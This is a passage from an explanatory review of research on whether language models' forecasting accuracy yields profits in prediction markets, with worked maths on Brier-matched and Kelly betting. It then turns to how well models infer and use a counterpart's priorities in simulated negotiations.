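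If the model also chooses "no" at 20% when the prompt supplies the 30%, it is misusing probabilities. If it bets correctly with the supplied number, and its other bets match the probability it reports after seeing the price but not the one it reported before, the price has changed its estimate. If its bets match neither report, the numbers it states probably don't guide its choices. Comparing the separate bets with those made in the same message as the reported probability would show how much of Barkan and colleagues' result depends on the model having just stated a number.

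The contracts need unequal payoffs. If success earns $1 and failure costs $3, a profit-maximising model should accept only when its confidence is above 75%. If success earns $3 and failure costs $1, it should accept above 25%. A model that acts on its reported confidence should therefore move its threshold between about 75% and 25% as the payoffs change. A model that always accepts above 60% would look rational at even odds, as the models did in the original experiment, but would fail this test because its threshold stays fixed. The same change in payoffs would work for answering and abstaining, with a penalty for wrong answers replacing the cost of failed code.

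## Do more accurate forecasters earn more in prediction markets?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" contract does the reverse. Traders buy a contract when its price is below what they expect it to pay on average, which pushes the price up, and sell when the price is above that, which pushes it down. People therefore read a price of 45 cents for a "Yes" contract as a 45% chance that the event will happen.

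Profit is an imperfect test of a forecaster's accuracy. Forecasters can't expect to make money by simply repeating the market's price, but some lose money despite being more accurate than the market, and some less accurate ones make a profit.

### Better forecasts, poor returns

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores accuracy and returns separately. The paper tested 23 models on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. Each model received the same news and market prices and gave a probability for every contract. A simple rule then bet $1 in each market on the side with the higher expected payout, given the model's probability.

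| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Money back per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but lost almost six cents per dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate than Grok-4 but lost less. The margins of error are wide (four to ten cents for the returns), so the order could easily change with more events.

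Part of the losses comes from the betting rule, which requires a bet in every market, even when the model agrees with the price. A bettor who used the market's own probabilities lost about ten cents per dollar, and one who used GPT-5's forecasts lost a little over half as much.

The average scores also don't show when the models were more accurate than the market. Some were more accurate long before an event, but prices reflected late news faster than the models' forecasts did, so Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the last three hours.

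Training an agent to be more accurate can lower its earnings. Jang, Kim and Zhang (*The Losing Winner*, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether the Bitcoin market would rise, fall or stay roughly flat the next day. The trained model got more days right than the original but earned less in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a return of −14.8% for the model's most accurate version.

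The training rewarded correct labels regardless of how far the price moved. Suppose Bitcoin moves by 1% on nine days and by 12% on the tenth. A trader who is right on the first nine days and wrong on the tenth loses about 3% in total. Another who is right on the tenth day and on only four of the others gains about 11%. The experiment shows that a poorly chosen measure of accuracy can reward the wrong skill. It doesn't show that better probabilities lose money, because the share of correct labels isn't a proper score for probabilities.

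### A bet that matches the score

Gu and colleagues worked out a way to bet that turns better accuracy into an expected profit. When accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the bettor holds 2(p − q) contracts on each outcome, where p is the forecast probability and q is the price. A negative number means selling.

Write y for 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each contract then gains y − q, so the profit on that outcome is 2(p − q)(y − q). Multiplying out the brackets on both sides confirms that

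2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

The expression in square brackets is the squared error of the price minus that of the forecast. Gu and colleagues call it the score gap, and it is positive when the forecast was more accurate. The last term, the divergence, is the squared distance between the forecast and the price. Adding up the outcomes and allowing for the effect of the bet on the price gives

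expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The liquidity loss arises because only a limited number of contracts are available at the best price. Suppose a trader wants 100 contracts, and other traders offer 60 at 50 cents and the rest at 52 cents. The 100 contracts cost $50.80 instead of $50, so the liquidity loss is 80 cents.

Under any proper score, a forecaster who beats the market's score and holds the position matched to that score has a positive expected profit, provided the divergence between the forecast and the price is at least as large as the liquidity loss. The matched position is the slope of Savage's convex curve for the score at the forecast p minus its slope at the price q. For the logarithmic score, this is ln p − ln q on each outcome.

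The formula also explains how a less accurate forecaster can profit. Suppose a forecaster says 90%, the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and there is no liquidity loss.

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Price | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| True chance | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Contracts held | 0.8 | −0.8 | |
| Score gap | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Divergence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
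| Expected profit | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

If a forecast for "Yes" is 30 points above the true probability and the market price is 10 points below it, the market is more accurate, but the forecaster is still right that "Yes" is underpriced. With two outcomes and no trading costs, any bet on the underpriced side has a positive expected profit, however exaggerated the forecast behind it.

Divergence alone does not produce a profit. If the true chance were 50%, as the price implies, the score gap would be −0.32, which would exactly cancel the divergence. A forecaster that disagrees with the market at random should therefore expect to break even before costs while scoring much worse than the market.

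A more accurate forecaster can also lose money by betting the same amount on every event. For example, suppose ten markets each have a price of 50 cents. In nine of them, the forecaster says 52% and the true probability is 45%. In the tenth, the forecaster correctly says 80%. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the market because its advantage in the tenth market outweighs its slightly larger errors in the other nine. But if it buys one "Yes" contract in each market, it expects to lose 5 cents in each of the nine and gain 30 cents in the tenth, for a total expected loss of 15 cents. If it instead buys 2(p − q) contracts, where p is its forecast and q is the price in dollars, it buys 0.04 contracts in each of the nine markets and 0.6 in the tenth, for an expected profit of about 16 cents.

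Some older prediction markets tied profit more closely to accuracy. In these markets, a program called an automated market maker sold the contracts and raised the price by a fixed formula as people bought. If a trader moved the price all the way to their own forecast, their liquidity loss exactly equaled the divergence, so their expected profit equaled the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest markets today, match buyers with sellers instead, so a trader's profit also depends on the available offers and how much they choose to bet.

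### The Kelly rule

The stakes that maximise the logarithm of wealth, which Pal and colleagues used to judge their models' bets, come from a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. When a bettor reinvests the winnings, each bet multiplies their wealth by some factor, and long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of that factor. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth on "Yes", a win multiplies it by 1 + f(1 − q)/q and a loss by 1 − f. The Kelly rule chooses f to maximise

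p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which gives f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

In March 2026, a trading agent built by Wang and colleagues estimated an 82% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month. A contract on that outcome cost 34.6 cents, so the Kelly stake was (0.82 − 0.346)/(1 − 0.346), or 72.5% of the agent's money. The agent recommended a quarter of that because its estimate might be wrong. People who use the Kelly rule often scale down this way.

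The Kelly rule gives the fastest long-run growth if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the rule can lose money even for a forecaster who is more accurate than the market. With three outcomes, a Kelly bettor with $1 spends p dollars on each. Gu and colleagues give this case:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Price | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
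| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Kelly: money spent | $0.64 | $0.32 | $0.04 |
| Kelly: expected payout | $0.08 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Brier-matched: contracts | −0.32 | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| Brier-matched: expected profit | $0.224 | $0 | −$0.084 |

The forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the prices, with a total squared distance of 0.92 against 0.98, but the Kelly bettor gets back an average of only 72 cents on a dollar. This bettor spends most of the dollar on the first outcome, despite thinking it overpriced, as protection in case it happens. The Brier-matched bettor sells that outcome and expects to make 14 cents. Few real markets are this badly wrong, but the case shows that better accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a profit.

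Gu and colleagues also prove that their method is essentially the only one with this guarantee. Any substantially different rule loses money in expectation in some case where the forecaster is more accurate than the market. The guarantee is only that the expected profit is positive, so another rule can still earn more in a particular market.

### Current accuracy and simulated returns

Models have become much better forecasters since the Prophet Arena results of 2025. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models narrowed, but didn't close, the gap with human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best systems are now about level with top human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from Metaculus. The professionals led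 by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap had been 20 points. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026.

The leading models are also slightly more accurate than market prices. Gu and colleagues analysed 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events. They count 18 models, although some are the same model with a different prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had better Brier scores than the prices, by 0.003 to 0.008. All the others had worse scores than the prices.

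The researchers then simulated bets at the historical prices. The table gives returns as percentages of the money staked. The first three columns of figures use the Brier-matched bet, and the last gives the approximate return from staking the same amount in every market.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return | Return with equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +9 |
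| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | +4 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +4 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −3 |

The most accurate models made money, and the matched bets earned far more than equal-stake bets. But GPT-5.5 also made money with prompt B, despite being less accurate than the market. GPT-5.4's score gap and divergence almost cancel out, as we would expect if its disagreements with the price contained no useful information.

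GPT-5.5's forecasts seem to have moved too far from the price, but often in the right direction. If a user had moved only a quarter of the way from the price to each forecast, the profit would have fallen from 16.8 to 4.2 and the divergence from 32.2 to 2.0. The score gap, which is the profit minus the divergence, would have risen from −15.4 to +2.2, making the blended forecasts more accurate than the market. The fraction of a quarter comes from the same data, so a different fraction might work better on new events. Still, the profit suggests that the forecasts contain useful information, which comparing Brier scores directly would not show.

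Two forecasters with the same Brier score can earn very different amounts. Gu and colleagues simulated four forecasters on 27,516 real markets, varying how far each one moved from the market price and how often its large disagreements with that price were right. With bets matched to the Brier score, the forecasters earned between 38% and 49% when all four beat the market's Brier score by the same margin, and lost between 30% and 77% when all four trailed it by the same margin. The losing forecasters lost less with bets matched to the logarithmic score, because those bets put less money on the largest disagreements.

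These simulations used actual buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets didn't move them. The comparison with the Kelly rule also relies on an incorrect formula. The paper's appendix divides by 1 − q for every bet, where q is the price of "Yes", but the correct formula for "No" divides by q. If "Yes" costs 90 cents and the forecast is 50%, the correct stake on "No" is 44% of the bettor's money. The paper's formula gives 400%, and the simulation let the bettor borrow the difference. The Kelly rule lost everything for several models, but this may be due more to the incorrect formula than to the rule itself.

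### Twenty-six days of trading

Gu and colleagues also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. A program calculated Brier-matched positions from the model's probabilities and adjusted them every two hours. The account grew to $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%, although only about half of the trades made money.

A few trades account for much of the gain. Without the three best and three worst, the return falls from 80% to 24%. One profitable trade was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. The "Yes" price was 66 cents, but the model identified that the order in the news dated from 18 April, one day too early to count. Its probability for "Yes" fell from about 77% to 31%, and the agent bought "No" at 37 cents. The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23, about 12% of its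 total profit.

In another trade, the model correctly predicted that an official count of US oil reserves would miss a withdrawal that had just begun. The agent made $45.65 on that contract. This trade was in late March, before the stated test period, so it may not belong to the same $200 account.

The researchers set most of their market-selection rules in advance. They separately excluded a contract on the month's "top AI model" because its terms didn't specify a ranking. That objection is reasonable, but the account is so small that one exclusion could noticeably change the result.

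The agent often sold contracts before the event was settled. For instance, it bought "Yes" contracts on oil reserves for 12 cents and sold them for 87. A trader who does this needs to predict the next price, which depends on what other traders will believe. Gu and colleagues' formula still applies, with the next price in place of the true outcome. Profit from such trades is evidence of skill at predicting the market, which usually but not always requires predicting the event.

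### The same forecasts with different trading rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang and colleagues replayed 58 trades that their agent had considered on Polymarket, keeping the original prices and forecast probabilities and changing only the trading rule.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looks underpriced | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same contracts, with stakes proportional to the apparent advantage | 58 | −55.5% |
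| $10 where the advantage is above five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on contracts that pass checks on data, confidence, liquidity and risk | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same checks, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

The same forecasts produced all five returns, but the returns differed so much that someone who saw only them might think they came from five forecasters of very different ability. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

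The worst rule closely resembles the Brier-matched bet. Both put more money on larger disagreements with the price, although one sets the number of dollars and the other the number of contracts. The result shows how much the matched bet can lose when a forecaster's largest disagreements with the price are wrong. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a profit only to forecasters who beat the market.

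The success of the last rule is harder to interpret. It used the same 42 contracts as the rule above it, so the improvement came entirely from the stakes. The Kelly formula puts more money on expensive contracts, which may have happened to do well. The researchers also tested their own agent's rule on only a few dozen trades, some of which hadn't settled. In a larger set of 132 trades with equal stakes, the return was 5.9%, but the margin of error was large enough that the true return could be zero.

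### Costs, luck and the design of the test

Fees can wipe out the profit from a more accurate forecast. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Suppose an event has a true chance of 53%, and the market's midpoint is 50 cents. If the cheapest "Yes" contract costs 51 cents, a buyer expects to gain 2 cents before the fee and only a quarter of a cent after it.

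Arora and Malpani replayed trading in four Kalshi events. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, lost 2.77% of its starting money, while a rule that used only recent price movements and made no forecasts about the events gained 1.67%. An agent that traded at random lost only 0.13%, mainly because it bought far fewer contracts than the model. Four events are too few to show which approach is best, but the results show that an agent's profit can come from something other than good forecasts.

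The largest live test supports the same conclusion. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost money, with returns from −16.0% to −30.8%. On Polymarket, where they could choose from many more markets, the same models lost an average of 1.1% over the final month. One of the six made no trades there. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the others chose markets better or found more favourable prices.

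The share of winning bets was also a poor guide to returns. On Polymarket, an early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost 1.85% of its money. GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its bets and lost 0.09% of its money. A trader can win often by buying expensive contracts that earn little when they win, or win rarely by buying cheap ones that earn a lot.

Luck can hide a small advantage for a long time. If a contract costs 50 cents and has a true chance of 53%, the expected profit reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,100 independent bets with no costs. If costs reduce the expected gain to a quarter of a cent per contract, that rises to about 160,000 bets. Brier scores have the same problem. If the forecaster correctly says 53%, the expected gap between its score and the market's reaches twice its standard error after about 4,400 events. This takes more events than the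 profit test without costs because, for an exactly correct forecast, the expected gap is half the expected profit from a bet whose profit varies as much as the gap.

Short trading records can mislead. In Prediction Arena, the early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after less than four weeks and finished down 20%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that no stock-trading run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the stock market would explain, and that a year of trading wasn't enough to distinguish most of the models. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed much larger groups of cryptocurrency agents, including 3,505 accounts that users had funded with their own money, and found no sign that the agents could predict the direction of prices.

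*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a fairly small model to forecast at least as accurately as OpenAI's o1, and estimated a return of over 10% in simulated bets on Polymarket. This result and those of the newer models in Gu and colleagues' data suggest that good forecasts can earn money when a sensible program places the bets. However, most of the evidence comes from simulations, where finding someone to trade with is easier than in a real market.

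A large return can also come from very few events. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that someone who believed Polymarket's prices and traded against Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national US presidential race but lost money on races for governor. A presidential race has only one result, so the 73-cent return is weak evidence that Polymarket's forecasts were better. The paper attributes another apparent profit to the exchange's rules rather than better forecasting.

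### Does the theorem favour scoring probabilities alone?

Gu and colleagues' theorem strengthens the case for collecting probabilities. An evaluator can use the forecasts, prices and outcomes to calculate what matched bets would have earned before liquidity losses, without having the model trade.

The score alone doesn't determine which forecaster would earn more. Under the logarithmic score, GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger score gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.7 against 7.5) but a lower return (23.3% against 28.4%). Profit depends on whether a forecaster disagrees with the price in the right direction, and on how much it bets when it does. An evaluator who cares about profit therefore needs the prices as well as the Brier score. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't need to know a forecaster's advantage over a market, so the ordinary score is more relevant to them.

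The theorem also assumes that the bettor uses the matched stake and follows the stated probability, which Pal and colleagues' models often failed to do. Zhang and colleagues judged their models by their trades and didn't score separate probability forecasts, so the losses could have come from bad estimates, bad trades or costs. They could have asked each model for a probability at every decision and had a program use it to place matched bets from a second account. A large difference between the two accounts would be evidence that the model's trading decisions contributed to its losses.

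## Does knowing what the other side wants bring a better deal?

In a negotiation, the most useful information is often what the other side wants. Researchers who run negotiation experiments set this by assigning each side private payoffs, so they can compare a model's beliefs about the other side with that side's true payoffs, and compare the model's offers with its own payoffs. A model that misjudges the other side's payoffs has made an error of belief. One that judges them correctly and still gets a poor deal may have decided badly, or may not have been trying to get the best deal for itself.

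### A deal over two issues

Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating the price and delivery date of a car. The buyer needs the car soon, so they get 70 points from the fastest delivery and only 30 from the lowest price. The seller gets 70 points from the highest price and 30 from the slowest delivery. Terms in between are worth a proportional share. Each side has another offer worth 40 points, so neither should accept a deal worth less than that minimum, called the reservation value.

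| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 |
| Highest price, fastest delivery | 70 | 70 |
| Highest price, delivery 57% of the way from slowest to fastest | 40 | 83 |

Two negotiators who don't know each other's priorities might meet halfway on both price and delivery. If either knows what the other cares about, they can trade a high price for fast delivery and each gain 20 points.

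A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Meeting halfway fails this test, and the other two deals in the table pass. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks out one efficient deal by maximising the product of the two sides' gains over their reservation values:

(buyer's points − 40) × (seller's points − 40).

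The product is 100 for meeting halfway, 900 for the trade and zero for the deal that leaves the buyer with 40. That last deal is the best for a seller who knows both the buyer's priorities and reservation value. Knowing what the other side wants can therefore help both sides, or let one side take nearly all the gains.

People often miss such trades. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain that negotiators hide their priorities because the other side could exploit them, and that finding good trades across many issues is hard even with full information. They cite a review of 32 studies in which people who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to agree on it in one deal out of five.

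### Telling one side what the other wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, type of car and warranty, and each side's payoffs changed at random from trial to trial. In some trials, one or both sides received a list that ranked the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

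On their scale, 1 is a side's ideal contract and 0 is its reservation value, which they set at its worst possible contract.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Qwen3: buyer | Qwen3: seller | Qwen3: no deal | DeepSeek: buyer | DeepSeek: seller | DeepSeek: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
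| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

When only the Qwen3 seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The safest conclusion is that the seller's information helped the buyer and didn't help the seller.

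These averages may cover only completed deals, as those in the paper's second experiment do. If so, a fairer comparison would count each failed negotiation as 0. The Qwen3 buyer's average then barely changes (0.57 to 0.56), while the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31. The DeepSeek buyer still gains.

The researchers measured beliefs by having another model read the negotiators' written reasoning and extract what each negotiator thought the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of a negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly. In one trial, an informed buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, which were the seller's top three priorities.

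Two further measures describe each new offer. For every term, let Δ be the change from the agent's previous offer, as a share of the possible range. Let d be +1 or −1 for the direction the agent believes the other side wants, and s the same for the direction the agent itself wants. Then

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms the agent's reasoning mentions

own gain = average of s × Δ over the agent's top priorities.

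Suppose a seller believes that the buyer wants a low price and a high trade-in allowance. The seller cuts the price by 0.2 of its range and lowers the allowance by 0.1 of its range. The concession is 0.2. If price and trade-in are the seller's top two priorities, the seller's gain is (−0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = −0.05.

When agents made concessions, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. With Qwen3, this gain was lowest for both sellers and buyers when only their own side was informed.

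The final contracts show the same weakness. When the two sides wanted different car types, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the car type or interior didn't get a higher price in return (the average difference was under $1,000).

In 123 trials involving a sedan, the final price correlated with the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so the correlation doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final one. But a buyer who hardly cares about price should be willing to pay more in exchange for other terms, and there was little sign of that.

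### A required trade

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by making both agents plan a trade before every offer. Each agent had to name something to give, something to ask for in return, and a package combining the two.

| Qwen3 | No deal | Buyer | Seller | Distance from nearest efficient deal | Distance from Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 5% | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 0.240 |
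| Uninformed, plan | 5% | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 0.255 |
| Informed, no plan | 13% | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 0.228 |
| Informed, plan | 20% | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 0.207 |

The plan didn't make deals more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's undid the exchange the buyer had proposed.

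Sharing information brought deals closer to efficiency, with or without a plan, so the models made some use of it. The rise in failed negotiations from 13% to 20% is weaker evidence that the plan did harm, because the uninformed condition without a plan was the same in both experiments, yet 13 of 100 negotiations failed in one and 5 in the other. Other kinds of structure may work better. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that structured protocols improved results compared with free conversation.

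### Poor decisions or generous sellers?

The prompt repeated the list of priorities at every turn, so the high accuracy of informed agents mainly shows that they took note of it. This is an advantage in a test of decisions, much like giving GPT-5.5 a probability and asking only what to do. However, the list left out the other side's reservation value, the least it would accept. Cosentino and colleagues argue that a strategic agent would push the other side down to that value, but an agent can't do that precisely without knowing it.

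The measure of own gain also underrates good negotiators. It compares each offer with the agent's previous one, and a seller who opens with its ideal contract has to come down to reach a deal. The seller's own gain can be positive on a turn when it takes back an earlier concession, but its gains over the whole negotiation can't add up to more than zero, however well it bargains. A trade can also take two turns, with a concession in one and a demand in the next. The uncompensated concessions in the final contracts are better evidence of poor bargaining.

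They are evidence of poor *decisions* only if the seller was trying to maximise its own payoff. The prompt did include that goal, along with an instruction that informed agents should never give away for free what the other side wanted. But it also included the line "Making a deal is important!" and an instruction to converge on mutually beneficial terms. A seller could reasonably read this as a request to give up some of its payoff to reach agreement.

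Buyers received the same instructions, so the wording alone doesn't explain why sellers gave up more. Models may have learned to treat a customer's wishes as requests. A seller would then treat a list of the buyer's priorities as a list of things to provide. Its concessions would reflect a preference but could easily be mistaken for an error, like the cautious choices between gambles.

Comparing providers gives some support to the idea of a learned habit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. When selling to the other companies' best models, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the gains, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini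 3 Pro. Generous selling may therefore be partly a Qwen trait, although the DeepSeek sellers in the car experiment conceded in much the same way.

The models in Liang and Xu's study also leaned towards even splits. In bargaining theory, the more patient side gets a larger share. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's theoretical share was about 13%, but buyers got 40%. Buyers got 71% when they were much more patient, compared with a theoretical 91%. The models may have preferred fair splits or failed to use their advantage, and we can't tell which from the contracts alone.

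An experimenter could distinguish generosity from poor bargaining by telling the seller that it gains nothing from the buyer's satisfaction, and asking it to choose between two complete contracts with stated payoffs for both sides. A seller that picks the contract with the lower payoff for itself prefers to be generous. One that picks the higher payoff, but doesn't reach such contracts when negotiating, has trouble bargaining.

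Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model believes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied games in which players lack some information about each other. Probes of a model's internal activity recovered opponents' strategies significantly better than the model's own statements did. Models also often failed to act on their beliefs, whether researchers measured those beliefs from internal activity or from statements. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two possible actions but returned in games with three. Unreliable reasoning text matters less for the informed car sellers, because their prompt contained the correct information regardless of what they wrote about it.

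### Working out what the other side wants

Real negotiators are rarely told the other side's priorities, so they have to infer them. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, were early to test this skill separately. They divided negotiation into understanding the situation, labelling what each remark does, modelling the partner and writing replies, and built 35 tasks from records of human negotiations. GPT-4 was the best model tested at inferring a partner's priorities. Experts rated its replies as coherent as people's, but less strategic on one of two datasets, where GPT-4 scored 4.04 out of 5 and people scored 4.39.

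Those tasks scored each skill on conversations between people, so a model's inferences had no effect on any deal. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored both beliefs and deals in 160 negotiations between models. The two sides had opposed interests on some of the five issues, but on one they wanted the same thing. The models reached agreement 96% of the time and lost 20.5% of the available joint value. Only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto efficient, and 76.6% missed the best outcome on the shared issue. A deal drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on Pareto efficiency and the shared issue, but would have lost slightly more joint value (24.1%).

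The beliefs were also weak in this study. After each negotiation, a model read the transcript from one side's position and named the other side's top priority correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was roughly calibrated on average, meaning that its average confidence was close to its accuracy, but it had almost no discrimination, because it was almost as confident when it was wrong (52.0%) as when it was right (53.7%).

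Li and colleagues found that the reader's errors came partly from assuming that the other side shared its priorities. They kept the transcript the same and changed only the reader's own payoffs. The reader named the other side's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its payoffs matched the other side's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed.

More accurate beliefs about what the other side wanted went with only slightly better deals. The half of negotiations with more accurate beliefs lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the other half. But one model answered all the questions about beliefs, even for transcripts written by a different model, so its answers may not match what the negotiators believed at the time.

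Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues tested several ways of estimating priorities during a negotiation. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), six parties, all played by GPT-4.1, discussed plans for a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The researchers' own method keeps a set of hypotheses about what each party wants and updates their probabilities after every offer and statement. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and one gives funding 50% of a party's total weight while the other gives it 20%. If the party then stresses funding, the odds become 50 to 20, making the first hypothesis 71% likely.

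| How parties estimated the others' priorities | Lead party's squared error | All six agreed, lead party estimating | All six agreed, everyone estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 guessed the payoffs directly | 163 | 40% | 32% |
| Updating from offers | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| Updating from offers and statements | 159 | 46% | 62% |

Without any explicit estimates, all six parties agreed 37% of the time. Direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the best method but led to full agreement about half as often when everyone made them. Updating from offers alone was the least accurate method, yet it led to far more agreement than guessing. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did well because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties. But updating from offers alone had the most uneven errors of the three, so that can't be the whole explanation. Keeping one running estimate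 may also have made the parties' offers more consistent from round to round.

Poker gives a clearer case of mistaken beliefs. A player has to judge from an opponent's bets which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and a computer can calculate the correct probabilities. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 such judgements from Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. It gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its revisions as play went on were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. Players with these beliefs would fold too often even if they knew exactly what odds they needed to call a bet. The car sellers, by contrast, had the right information but got little from it.

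### Newer models and clearer instructions

Recent models win some concessions when they negotiate. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated business and haggled with suppliers. Accepting a supplier's opening price scores 0.50, and bargaining down to the supplier's cost would score 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.81, and Kimi K2.6 lowest, at 0.60.

Results are less impressive when a deal has several terms. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) scored sellers by their own payoff on contracts with seven to ten terms, where 1 is the seller's ideal. Despite their greater general ability, Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515 on average) and GPT-5.6 Terra (0.504) did about the same as Gemma 4 12B (0.525), a much smaller open model. Neither study compared negotiators who knew the other side's priorities with negotiators who didn't, so the results don't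 show whether these models would use that knowledge better than Qwen3 did.

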